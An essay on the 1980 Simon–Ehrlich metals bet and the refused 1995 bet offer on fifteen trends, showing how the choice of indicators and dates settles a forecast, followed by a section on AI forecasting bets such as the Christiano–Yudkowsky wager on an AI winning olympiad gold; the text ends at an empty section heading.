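# The Ehrlich–Schneider bet offer of 1995 and the choice of indicators that settle a forecast

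## The metals bet of 1980, the offer of 1995 and Simon's refusal

In May 1995 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet the economist Julian Simon that fifteen trends, most of them environmental, would get worse over ten years. Simon had been inviting bets of this kind for years, but he turned this one down, saying that most of the fifteen trends did not measure how well people live. Like Simon and his challengers, people who disagree about the future often also disagree about which observations would show who was right. Forecasters have since had the same difficulty with artificial intelligence.

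### The metals bet

Ehrlich, a Stanford professor who died in March 2026 at 93, made his name with *The Population Bomb* (1968), a bestseller arguing that the human population was outgrowing what the planet could supply. Schneider, a Stanford colleague, studied the causes and effects of climate change. Simon, who taught at the University of Illinois and later at Maryland, held nearly the opposite view to Ehrlich's. He thought that more people would produce more ideas, and that when scarcity raised prices, some of those people would look for substitutes and new supplies.

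In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*. He offered to stake $10,000 on his belief that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive in the long run, and he let his opponent choose the materials and the date. Ehrlich accepted together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. *ECON* (Dunn, 1997), a mailing-list copy of a *Wired* article, reports that they picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and bought, on paper, $200 worth of each at the prices of September 29, 1980. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after inflation ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, so the basket had fallen to about $424 in 1980 money. *Betting the Future of the Planet* (Sabin, 2013) points out that the choice of decade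 helped Simon.

Simon and Ehrlich then disagreed about what the metal prices had measured. The prices were an indicator, a measurable quantity used to judge whether a broader forecast was right. They served as a proxy for the scarcity of resources, which nobody measures directly. Simon thought price was an excellent proxy. In his March 1996 article *Resources and Population*, he wrote, "The economic scarcity of a resource is defined by its price." Ehrlich disagreed, at least after the bet. In 1995 he and Schneider called metal prices a matter of "marginal environmental importance", and he told a reporter that he "got schnookered".

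Simon collected these remarks in *The Ultimate Resource 2*, in pages that Bradley (2021) reprinted in *The Special Case of Paul Ehrlich*. Simon compared them with the acceptance of 1980, in which Ehrlich's group had said they would take the offer "before other greedy people jump in". This is a fair criticism, since people who think a test is beside the point do not usually hurry to take it. Ehrlich later explained his change of mind to a friend of thirty years, who recalled in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* that Ehrlich admitted he had not known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets drive commodity prices down. He had also come to see the importance of public goods, such as clean air and a stable climate. Nobody buys or sells these, so Simon's measure of scarcity, which relies on prices, cannot detect their loss.

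Robin Hanson, who advocated betting to settle scientific disputes, had little patience with requests for a better test. In a 1990 paper he complained that academics gain mainly by telling a good story, whether or not they turn out to be right, and he wanted them to stake something on their claims. In *Could Gambling Save Science?*, Hanson (1995) wrote that after Simon's victory, editorial writers conceded the metals bet and challenged Simon to bet on "a more meaningful indicator", but would not put up any money themselves. He added that Ehrlich would not bet again either. The paper appeared in the first issue of a journal's 1995 volume, but its statement about Ehrlich was out of date by May, when Ehrlich named fifteen indicators he found meaningful and offered to bet money on each.

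### The exchange in the *San Francisco Chronicle*

By then Simon had widened his challenge well beyond metals. In *Happy Earth Day*, a letter dated May 1, 1995, he offered to bet a week's or a month's pay and told his opponent to pick the trend, the area of the world and the future year. On May 12 the *Chronicle* printed his essay "Earth's Doomsayers Are Wrong", which made the same challenge in slightly different words. He repeated it in his March 1996 article for the newsletter of the American Physical Society. Each time he made a claim about the record so far and offered to bet on the future.

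| Date | What Simon claimed had improved | What Simon offered to bet would improve |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 1995 | "every single measure of material and environmental welfare" | "just about any trend pertaining to material human welfare" |
| May 12, 1995 | "every measure of material and environmental welfare" | "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" |
| March 1996 | "almost every measure of material and environmental human welfare" | "any trend in material human welfare" |

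Simon's claim of May 1995 covered the environment, but his offer to bet did not, or at least not obviously. Ehrlich and Schneider could therefore quote him correctly and say that they were answering his claim that every environmental trend was favorable. Simon could also quote his own words correctly and say that he had only ever offered to bet on human welfare.

By March 1996 Simon had retreated from "every" to "almost every" and had added "human" before "welfare", but his offer to bet was as broad as before. Letting an opponent choose the trend is safe only if all trends are improving, because if nineteen in twenty are, the opponent will choose the twentieth. Feynman (1997), in a reply on the mailing list where Dunn had posted, called Simon's offer "far too open" because an opponent had only to find a small enough area and a problem that comes as a by-product of something many people want.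 Simon had conceded in the Earth Day letter that there would always be "temporary and local exceptions", yet he then invited his opponents to name the place and the year.

Ehrlich and Schneider took up the challenge in the *Chronicle* within days. The Scientist's *Notebook*, a report from the time, dates their column May 15, while Simon's book seems to date it May 18, the day Schneider gives for Simon's refusal. They offered to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends, most to be judged by comparing 2004 with 1994. Five concerned the air and the climate, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and sulfur dioxide emissions in Asia. Seven concerned land, crops, forests, fisheries and species, including the rice and wheat grown per person. The other three concerned deaths from AIDS, sperm counts together with reproductive disorders, and the wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of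 humanity.

Each side would have risked $1,000 on each of the fifteen bets. A bettor with a probability *p* of winning one of them expects to gain 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. So Simon had reason to take the whole package only if he expected to win more than half of the bets. In the metals bet, by contrast, the payment grew with the change in price, and as Financial Advisor noted, Ehrlich's possible loss was limited while Simon's was not. A basket of metals cannot lose more than its whole value, but its price can rise without limit.

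The new terms took almost no account of how much a trend worsened. Two of the items included the word "significantly", but in the others a slight decline would have paid as much as a collapse. This would matter little for a forecast of slow deterioration, but Ehrlich had become famous for predicting famine and breakdown, and he could have won most of the bets without either happening.

The terms also lacked a complete resolution criterion, the rule a bet needs to fix in advance which observation decides it, from which source and on which date. Ehrlich's group had settled the metals bet by looking up five prices. The 1995 list had dates, but as Paul and Anne Ehrlich later printed it in their book *Betrayal of Science and Reason* (1996), it named no data sources, and some of its terms, such as "fertile cropland", had no agreed measurement. If Simon had accepted, the parties would still have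 had much to negotiate.

Simon refused, telling the *Chronicle*, "I do not offer to bet on the progress of particular physical conditions," and giving the ozone layer as an example. Schneider (1996) quoted the remark in a reply to Simon's newsletter article and objected scornfully that the decline of the ozone layer was surely a loss of environmental welfare. But the ozone layer, which both men were discussing, was not on the list of indicators. The offer covered ozone near the ground, where it is a component of smog that damages lungs and crops, and where an increase is harmful.

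### Simon's reasons

Simon's best-known defense is a comparison with sport, which he made in a 1997 interview with *Skeptic* magazine. He predicted that average performances at the next Olympics would beat those at the last. He said Ehrlich and the others did not want to bet on the performances but "on the conditions of the track, or the weather, or the officials". Runners can get faster on a worse track, so someone who was wrong about their performances can still win a bet on the track.

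Collins (2011), in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, accepted the forecast but thought the comparison left out the fact that the track affects the times. People may well be richer in 2050 than today in spite of climate change and lost species, and yet poorer than they could have been. This is a good reason to protect the environment, but it does not give Simon a reason to bet on its condition. He forecast that people would live better than before, and he could be right even if half of the possible gains had been lost.

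Simon put the same idea more exactly when he asked for "measures of actual welfare, rather than intermediate conditions". An intermediate condition, in his sense, may affect welfare without being part of it, as with carbon dioxide in the air. He never made a formal counter-offer, but *Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) lists the measures he mentioned: mortality and illness, life expectancy, calorie intake, food prices or food output, fish consumption including farmed fish, and deaths from skin cancer, which would reflect any harm from a thinner ozone layer. The Ehrlichs add leisure time and purchasing power to the list.

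Ehrlich and Schneider offered to bet that the ocean catch per person would fall. Simon expected fish farming to outproduce ocean fishing, so on his view the ocean catch could shrink while people ate more fish than ever. A falling catch was therefore compatible with both sides' views, and a bet on it could not have settled which was better. Total fish eaten per person would have been a fairer test. Firewood per person is a poor test for a similar reason, since people who can afford gas or electricity stop burning wood.

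But the objection about intermediate conditions does not apply to the whole list. AIDS deaths are a measure of mortality, which stands first among the measures Simon said he would accept. He had also proposed skin cancer deaths, so he could not reasonably have answered that deaths from a single disease can rise while people on the whole live longer, and that life expectancy is the better summary. Reproductive disorders, which made up half of another item, are illnesses in the ordinary sense.

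Simon's own earlier bets do not meet his standard either. The price of tungsten is not a measure of how well people live. His letter of May 1 also invited challengers to choose from trends that included "some measure of air or water pollution". Sulfur dioxide and ground-level ozone are air pollutants, so on the most natural reading of that letter, at least two of the fifteen trends he refused were ones he had asked for less than three weeks earlier.

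Desrochers and colleagues find two further reasons in Simon's writings. The first is government policy. Simon believed that people in free markets would find solutions to scarcity and pollution, but that governments could stop them by fixing prices, subsidizing waste or failing to protect property. Vincent Geloso, one of the three, applied this argument to fuel in an essay for AIER, an economic research institute. He wrote that countries with fuel subsidies account for more than a quarter of world oil consumption, and that studies estimate ending the subsidies would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 36 percent. If carbon dioxide is rising partly because governments subsidize oil, the rise is weak evidence against Simon's belief in free markets.

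This seems right as a reading of Simon's theory, but it comes late as a reason to refuse the bet. Simon's 1980 challenge covered only raw materials that governments did not control, while the 1995 challenge had no such condition. Adding one would also have been awkward, because Simon liked to cite cleaner air and water in rich countries as evidence for his view, and Sabin points out that these improvements came partly because environmentalists had pressed governments to regulate. Simon could hardly count the trends that policy had improved and exclude those it had made worse.

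The other reason is that pollution tends to rise while a country industrializes and to fall once its people are rich enough to care about it and pay to reduce it. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, and Simon held his own version of it. On this view, more sulfur dioxide over Asia in 2004 was to be expected before the air got cleaner. This is a reasonable objection to a ten-year window, but it fits poorly with an offer that let the opponent pick the year. It also works better for some pollutants than for others. City dwellers can see and smell smog, and their own government can act on it, whereas carbon dioxide is invisible and most of the benefit of cutting it goes to people in other countries.

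### The replies of Ehrlich and Schneider

In *Betrayal of Science and Reason* the Ehrlichs accused Simon of going back on his original challenge. The wording of the challenge supports them strongly on some items (AIDS deaths, the air pollutants) and less on others. The number of plant and animal species, for instance, can be tied to "material human welfare" only by an argument. Ehrlich and Schneider gave such an argument for nearly every item, but those arguments were themselves in dispute. For species, they argued that other species are working parts of humanity's life-support systems. Simon did not believe that the loss of species would affect people's lives, so a count of species could not have changed his mind.

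The Ehrlichs also defended choosing only bad trends. They argued that nobody needs to repair what is going well, and that governments make policy one area at a time, so a worsening trend calls for action whatever the others are doing. This is sound advice for a government, but it has little bearing on who forecasts better. Ehrlich and Schneider claimed only that many of the most important environmental trends were unfavorable, and winning all fifteen bets would have established no more than that. It would have been enough to refute Simon's claim that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved, but that claim was about the past, and one counterexample was sufficient. Carbon dioxide had already been rising for decades, so there was no need to wait until 2004.

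Ehrlich and Schneider chose as many as fifteen trends so that short-term fluctuations would not decide the bet by chance. This reasoning works for independent trends. With a 70% chance of winning each one, they would have had about a 95% chance of winning at least eight of the fifteen. But the trends were far from independent. Five were quantities per person, which population growth pushes down all at once, and three more were two greenhouse gases and the warming they cause. Fifteen such trends protect against bad luck much less than fifteen unrelated ones would, and they do not protect against a slanted selection, which was Simon's actual complaint.

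In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2008), the Ehrlichs said they hoped that Simon would retract his claim, that he would end up giving $10,000 to $15,000 to environmental charities, or that the public would see that he "blusters" and backs down when challenged. The sum suggests they expected to win nearly every bet, since thirteen wins and two losses would have netted only $11,000. The third hope depended on Simon refusing. The Ehrlichs called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". Caplan replied that bets are a great way to tone down rhetoric. He argued that Ehrlich had freely predicted mass starvation when no money was at stake, but settled for predicting rising inequality when it was.

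Caplan later defended the refusal more generally in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. He argued that anyone can write terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them, and that a bet is evidence only because both sides agreed beforehand that the measure counts. The results partly support him. Desrochers and colleagues found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the fifteen, while nearly all of Simon's preferred measures moved his way. Each side had mostly picked trends that it could win even if the other side's view of the world was correct. Still, Simon is a poor example of someone ambushed by one-sided terms, because he had told his opponents to choose the trend, the place and the year, and asked for a say in the terms only after he had seen them.

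The two sides had some common ground. Simon was willing to bet on food output and mortality, and Ehrlich and Schneider's list included rice and wheat grown per person and AIDS deaths. Simon wanted farmed fish included, while they had counted only the ocean catch, a difference they might have resolved by talking. However, Ehrlich had long refused to debate Simon face to face because he considered him a "fringe character", and by March 1996 Simon was attributing to Schneider, in print, a sentence that Schneider had never said. Simon still wrote that Ehrlich would not bet again, in the same book in which he quoted their 1995 column. Simon died in 1998, six years before any of the fifteen trends would have come due.

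## How the fifteen trends and Simon's own measures came out

Nobody paid in 2005, and for years nobody worked out who would have owed what. In April 2008 Caplan asked which of his Econlib readers knew the data well enough to say how many of the fifteen bets Ehrlich would have won (Econlib 2008). The first replies dealt only with AIDS. In 2021 Desrochers and colleagues published a full scoring, which they call the first comprehensive assessment. It appeared in two parts in *Social Science Quarterly*, the journal where Simon had issued his 1980 challenge.

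Desrochers and colleagues gave eleven of the fifteen claims to Ehrlich and Schneider and one to Simon for 2004, and left three undecided. At $1,000 a claim, with the undecided ones void, Simon would have owed $10,000. He would have owed $7,000 even if all three undecided claims had gone his way. When they repeated the exercise with the latest data they could find, nine claims went to Ehrlich and Schneider and three to Simon, with three undecided. Simon would still have owed $6,000.

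The table gives the direction of each trend in the public record. The study's own item-by-item scoring may differ where a claim is hard to measure.

| Claim about 2004, compared with 1994 | Direction by 2004 | Direction since |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warmer (2002–04 against 1992–94) | Warmer | Warmer still |
| 2. More carbon dioxide in the air | More | More still |
| 3. More nitrous oxide in the air | More | More still |
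| 4. More ozone in the lower atmosphere | Up in many regions, down in some | Much the same |
| 5. Significantly more sulfur dioxide emitted in Asia | More | Down steeply in China, up in India |
| 6. Less fertile cropland per person | Less cropland; no measure of "fertile" | Less still |
| 7. Less agricultural soil per person | Less farmland; no measure of soil | Less still |
| 8. Less rice and wheat grown per person (2002–04 against 1992–94) | Less | Back to about the starting level |
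| 9. Less firewood available per person in developing nations | No measure of "available" | No measure |
| 10. Significantly less virgin tropical moist forest | Less | Less still |
| 11. Smaller ocean catch per person | Smaller | Smaller still |
| 12. Fewer plant and animal species | Almost certainly fewer; no full count | The same |
| 13. More deaths from AIDS | More | Down about 70% from 2004 |
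| 14. Lower sperm counts and more reproductive disorders | Disputed | Disputed |
| 15. Wider wealth gap between richest and poorest tenths | Depends on the meaning of "gap" | The same |

Desrochers and colleagues hold that Simon's optimism "was largely validated", although he loses both of their tallies. They reach this conclusion because they also judge that many of the fifteen indicators were badly measured or of doubtful relevance, and that Simon's own measures, which mostly improved, count for more. Both judgments are defensible, but someone who thinks carbon dioxide matters a great deal can accept every number in the study and still reject its conclusion. Ehrlich's friend at Legal Planet argues that Ehrlich won in many respects.

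### Claims without an agreed measure

Scientists do not keep statistics on "fertile cropland". Desrochers and colleagues awarded that claim to Ehrlich and Schneider anyway, in a passage that Bet On It quotes. They reasoned that the population had grown so much that farmland per person must have shrunk, even allowing for drained wetlands and plowed pasture. This is a sound guess, but hardly the "simple logic" they call it, since farmers could in principle have cleared land as fast as the population grew. Their reasoning is also only about the area of farmland, not its fertility. If an acre yields a third more wheat than it used to, a farmer might well call it more fertile, and Ehrlich and Schneider had not ruled out that reading.

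Firewood has a different problem, because the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates how much wood people cut for fuel, whereas the claim was about how much they had available. A village may cut less because it has run out of trees or because it has bought gas stoves, and the estimate would be the same either way.

The number of species almost certainly fell between 1994 and 2004. Biologists have documented extinctions, and new species evolve far too slowly to replace the lost ones within ten years. But most species have no scientific name yet, so nobody can say how many disappeared. The two sides disagreed about the rate of loss, but the claim as worded would have paid the same for the loss of a few beetle species as for a mass extinction.

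Two other claims are ambiguous, though a few minutes' negotiation could have fixed them. The one on reproduction joined falling sperm counts to rising disorders with an "and", but did not say who would win if only one came true. The one on wealth did not say whether the gap would be measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that over the decade average wealth grows from $100,000 to $150,000 in the richest tenth and from $1,000 to $2,000 in the poorest tenth. The difference widens from $99,000 to $148,000, but the ratio falls from 100 to 75. Ehrlich would win if the gap meant the difference, and Simon would win if it meant the ratio.

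### Results that depend on the years

AIDS shows how much a closing date can matter. UNAIDS, the United Nations program on the disease, now estimates that deaths peaked at about 2.1 million in 2004, the year the bet would have ended. Its 2025 report put deaths in 2024 at about 630,000, probably below the 1994 level as well. Ehrlich and Schneider were right about 2004 and had good reasons, since untreated people usually die about a decade after infection and millions were already infected. They did not foresee how widely cheap antiretroviral drugs would spread. The choice of source would also have mattered, at least for a bet on the exact number, because in 2004 UNAIDS put that year's deaths at about 3.1 million, a figure it later cut by a third.

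Sulfur dioxide followed a similar course. China's official figures show emissions of about 22.5 million tonnes in 2004, a peak of nearly 26 million in 2006 and about 2.4 million in 2022, after the government made power plants clean their smoke. India's emissions grew, so Asia as a whole improved by less. China's emissions rose and fell roughly as Simon expected of industrializing countries, although regulation caused much of the fall.

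Rice and wheat production per person has varied less. FAO's production figures, divided by world population, give roughly 195 kilograms per person in 1992–94, 185 in 2002–04 and a little under 200 in 2023. FAO also reported record harvests of both crops for 2025. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won by about 5 percent in 2004 and would lose by perhaps 2 percent today, but neither margin is evidence of famine or abundance.

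A bet's start date can affect its outcome as much as its end date. The temperature claim used 1992–94 as its baseline, and those years were unusually cool because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, had put sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere. The world warmed between the two periods, but the eruption made the bet safer than the warming trend alone would have.

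The climatologist James Hansen had luckier timing in an earlier climate bet. Meadows, an environmental scientist and columnist, writes that Hansen won $100 from a skeptical colleague, Hugh Ellsaesser, when 1990 became the hottest year on record. Ellsaesser paid, said Hansen had "lucked out" and kept his opinion. Ellsaesser would have won if they had bet on a new record in 1992, 1993 or 1994, even though the same greenhouse gases were in the air.

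The metals bet has the same weakness. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran it over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than Simon. *On the Ehrlich–Simon Bet* (Lawn, 2010) concluded that neither man had shown skill and that Simon had been lucky. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analyzed the bet as an investment, with Simon as a seller of metal for future delivery, who profits if the price drops, and Ehrlich as the buyer. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022), the paper found that Ehrlich would have won slightly more than half of the ten-year periods between 1903 and 2015.

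These studies do not show that metals grow scarcer in the long run. Prices of the five metals swing widely, and ten years is short compared with the swings, so the result depends heavily on the starting year. Emmett and Grabowski argue that Simon should have bet against as many resources as possible, because chance events in single markets then tend to cancel out. Instead, he let Ehrlich pick five.

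### Fifteen claims and one growing population

Ehrlich and Schneider spread their bets, but this gave them limited protection because several of the trends were measured per person and so depended on population growth. World population grew by about 14 percent between 1994 and 2004, so any total that stayed constant fell by about 12 percent per person, whatever happened to the environment. The ocean catch in 2004 was close to its 1994 level, so nearly all of its decline per person came from population growth. Rice and wheat harvests grew by roughly 9 percent but still fell per person.

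A rough calculation shows how much less protection against bad luck the bets give when they are linked. If each claim has a 70% chance of winning and the bets are independent, the chance of winning a majority is 95%. If instead the five per-person bets always win or lose together, the three on greenhouse gases and temperature do too, and the other seven stay independent, the chance drops to about 83%. The risk of losing the majority by bad luck therefore more than triples. Real trends are not tied together this tightly, so the true chance would lie between 83% and 95%.

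The land claims had a more basic defect, because luck hardly affected their outcome. Demographers in 1995 could already tell that the population would grow substantially by 2004, since most of the future parents were alive. Ehrlich and Schneider conceded in their offer, which Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* reprints in full, that even if nobody paved over any farmland, "population growth will reduce per-capita acreage". They would have won that claim even if every farmer had looked after the soil perfectly.

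### Simon's measures

Almost all of Simon's preferred measures moved in his favor. In the figures that Bet On It quotes from the study, a baby born in 1994 could expect to live 66.1 years. Life expectancy was 2.6 years higher by 2004 and 6.5 years higher by 2018. The food supply, in calories per person, also rose. Fish consumption per person, including farmed fish, rose 7 percent from 1994 to 2004 and another 17 percent by 2015, or about a quarter in all, while the ocean catch per person fell.

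Caplan had asked why Ehrlich and Schneider bet on cropland instead of food production, on rice and wheat instead of calories, and on inequality instead of the income of the poorest tenth. For food, the choice of indicator reversed the result. Between 1994 and 2004, rice and wheat production per person fell, but the calories available per person rose because people got more of them from other foods. Rice and wheat were the two most important crops people consumed, as Ehrlich and Schneider said in justifying their claim, but they were not a good proxy for the whole diet.

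Desrochers and colleagues count skin cancer as Simon's one loss, because its rate, adjusted for the aging of the population, has risen mildly since 1995. The comparison is a little loose, since Simon had named deaths from skin cancer and they refer to "rates". Rates of diagnosis can rise simply because doctors look harder for the disease.

The results for Simon's measures also depend on the exact measure and dates chosen. He mentioned food prices as an alternative to food output, and FAO's inflation-adjusted index of world food prices was higher in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, than in 1994. Life expectancy is steadier, but the World Health Organization calculated that COVID-19 cut it by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021, back to its 2012 level, so a bet on it from 2012 to 2021 would have been close to a draw.

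Simon ran a larger risk that neither side seems to have noticed. He let his opponents choose the part of the world, and AIDS was about to reduce life expectancy in southern Africa by several years. Ehrlich and Schneider expected the disease to go on spreading in Africa. If they had bet that life expectancy in South Africa or Zimbabwe would be lower in 2004 than in 1994, they would have won. Life expectancy is a direct measure of welfare that Simon himself had named, so he could not have called it the condition of the track.

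### How much a result is worth as evidence

Both sides, then, would mostly have won the bets they wanted. How much such a win supports one view over the other depends on how probable the result was under each. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation if one view is right by its probability if the rival view is right. Multiplying the odds someone gave the first view beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

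The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The last column is for someone who starts out undecided between Ehrlich and Simon, at 50% each.

| Observation | Probability if Ehrlich is right | Probability if Simon is right | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in Ehrlich afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide rises | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| Life expectancy falls | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
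| Life expectancy rises | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |

A rise in carbon dioxide would have earned Ehrlich $1,000, but an onlooker would have learned almost nothing from it, because Simon expected it too. This is a general problem with bets at even odds. A bettor can make money by picking likely events, even when they are not much likelier on one view than on the other and an onlooker therefore learns little from them.

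On Bet On It, Caplan concludes from the mildness of the list that the mere prospect of betting makes people think better. That may be true, but the proposed terms would have paid for the direction of a trend and almost never for its size, so even a bettor who privately expected catastrophe had good reason to make mild claims. The list shows what Ehrlich thought he could win, but it is a poor guide to whether he had changed his mind.

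Simon's measures deserve the same suspicion. Life expectancy had been rising for decades, so he was about as likely to win on it as Ehrlich and Schneider were on carbon dioxide. With the invented numbers, the rise that actually happened moves an undecided person only modestly in Simon's favor, from 50% to 61%. Simon can't multiply the ratio behind that shift by similar ratios for calories and fish, because all three measures rise for much the same reasons, as people who get richer tend to eat better and live longer. His list still has one advantage over theirs, which is that a fall in world life expectancy, though unlikely, would have seriously weakened his view. Hardly any of the fifteen trends could have weakened either side's view as much by getting worse.

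All this depends on the 0.60. The Ehrlich of 1968, who predicted mass starvation within a decade or so, should have given continued gains in life expectancy a much lower probability, so the gains that followed count heavily against him. By the 1990s he was less specific. MasterResource, a free-market blog, quotes him as having no doubt that food would become scarce and very expensive "sometime in the next century". Someone who believes that can still put the chance of longer lives in 2004 at 0.95, as Simon did, which makes the ratio 1.

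### Harm that arrives after the window closes

Ehrlich's strongest reply to Simon relies on this delay. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and, passing the tenth floor, says that things are going well so far. According to Meadows, the reasoning behind the joke is that the planet can absorb some of what people do to it, but this capacity is shrinking. A farmer can lose topsoil for years and keep up the harvest with fertilizer. Measures of welfare keep improving while such buffers last, and decline only when it is too late to do much. On this argument, forecasters should watch the intermediate conditions that Simon dismissed.

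Harm can appear long after its cause, and Simon's own list contains an example. Skin cancer often appears decades after the sun exposure that caused it, so deaths in 2004 could indicate little about the state of the ozone layer in the 1990s. A win for Simon in a ten-year bet on those deaths would have shown hardly anything about whether ozone loss was dangerous. The effects of carbon dioxide take even longer, because much of what people emit stays in the air for centuries and sea level keeps rising long after the air has warmed.

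But the comparison with a man falling from a skyscraper assumes that there is ground below. Everybody agrees that the man will hit it, and physics gives the time to within a second. Simon denied that there was any ground in this case, since he expected people to respond to each shortage and end up better off. Most of the fifteen claims measured the speed of the fall, which could not settle that disagreement. Ehrlich would have had to say how much soil or forest the world could lose before people ate less, and by roughly what year. Without such a date, every good decade fits his view as well as Simon's. If he had set the date far enough off to allow for the buffers, the bettors would probably not have lived to settle the bet.

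## Bets on AI progress and the search for a test both sides accept

People who disagree about artificial intelligence have had trouble finding anything to bet on, even though many of them expect the decisive events within years, which should make their disagreements easier to settle than the one between Simon and Ehrlich. In three cases, people with opposed views agreed on terms, but the question they bet on was not always the one that divided them.

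### Two views that agreed about the near future

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on keeping advanced AI under human control, argued at length online about how suddenly such AI would arrive. Christiano expected weak early versions to earn money, attract investment and improve over years. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from little effect on the world to an overwhelming one with almost no warning.

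In one transcribed discussion, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, used the Wright brothers' airplane to explain the difference. For Yudkowsky, the first flight stands for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Flight arrived suddenly, and nobody could have foreseen it by studying trends in travel. Cotra explained that for Christiano, the first flight had already happened with something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI. In his version, the world was now in the decades when aircraft slowly became important.

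Both stories are compatible with almost anything that might happen in the next few years. Christiano had offered to bet on nearly any quantity, but Yudkowsky answered that a bet needs "an actual disagreement". Cotra then suggested a basket of performance measures, with Yudkowsky betting that more than a certain number would break from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky predicted that he would point to a trend, Christiano would say that he expected the same trend to continue, "and we fail to bet". He also expected scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI, to stay on trend, partly because developers aim at them.

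Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ended the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Yudkowsky's position is coherent, since someone can be more confident about how a process will end than about the path it will take. But it shares a weakness with Ehrlich's joke about the man falling from the skyscraper, because every ordinary year is consistent with it.

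### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could settle by a fixed date, which was whether an AI would reach gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano set out the terms of the bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI reaching gold in that period at 8% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%.

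The two men could not bet at even odds, because both would have wanted to bet against the AI. They staked reputation instead of money, and Christiano scored the bet by the likelihood ratio. If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 16 to 8, and Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, which is one doubling of the odds in his favor. An onlooker who began undecided would then be 67% confident in Yudkowsky. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92 to 84, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, and the onlooker would be 52% confident in him. This scoring avoids the main fault of the 1995 offer, because neither side earns credit for an event that both expect.

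A reader objected that a doubling was far too much for a question neither man had thought much about, and Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought other questions bore more directly on whether AI progress is smooth, but the two men could not find one on which they disagreed.

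Christiano was most confident about the hardest problem, and gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving it. He set a rule in advance for which problem would count as the hardest. It would be number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. In either of those cases, it would be number 3. One commenter pointed out that a problem can be hard for people and easy for machines, and gave an example from 2005 that a computer could prove in one line. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, estimated that a program built for the purpose might have won gold in 2015 by scoring 35 points on the five easier problems, while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth.

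In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both solved the first five problems but not the sixth. The president of the Olympiad confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance, because extra time or a choice among many attempts can make a large difference.

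Christiano had prepared for this by posting detailed rules shortly before the contest on the page of a public prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but he ruled out partial credit, more than four and a half hours for each day's problems, and any adjustment of the system after its makers had seen the questions. He later confirmed that an AI had won gold, so Yudkowsky won on the medal. The sixth problem counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics, and no AI had solved it. Christiano was right about the hardest problem but won nothing for it, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability of his own. AI has since gone far beyond school mathematics, but the bet ended with the 2025 Olympiad.

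The pair were lucky that the timing was clear, because their forecasts had different deadlines and they had left the ambiguity unresolved for more than three years. Yudkowsky's original 16% was for the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest. If an AI had first reached gold in autumn 2025, each could have claimed to be right, and Christiano admitted that in that case they "just weren't predicting the same event".

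They were less lucky with the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Five of the six problems were rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, so the medal was unusually easy to win. The sixth was rated 50, a level only two other problems had reached in that time. Epoch AI concluded that the result revealed little about progress, since earlier systems could already solve problems as hard as the five easier ones. The choice of problems affected this bet about as much as the choice of starting year affected the metals bet.

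I would be wrong, though, to call the event uninformative on that basis alone.

The criterion did not cover how the systems reached gold, which was arguably the bigger surprise. Christiano had thought the most likely route was a specialized theorem prover in a year when the threshold for gold was low. OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose language model without tools, and Google also used a language model, though with some olympiad-specific preparation. By then the link to the original argument had weakened. One reader of Christiano's post remarked in 2025 on having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

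### Seven milestones

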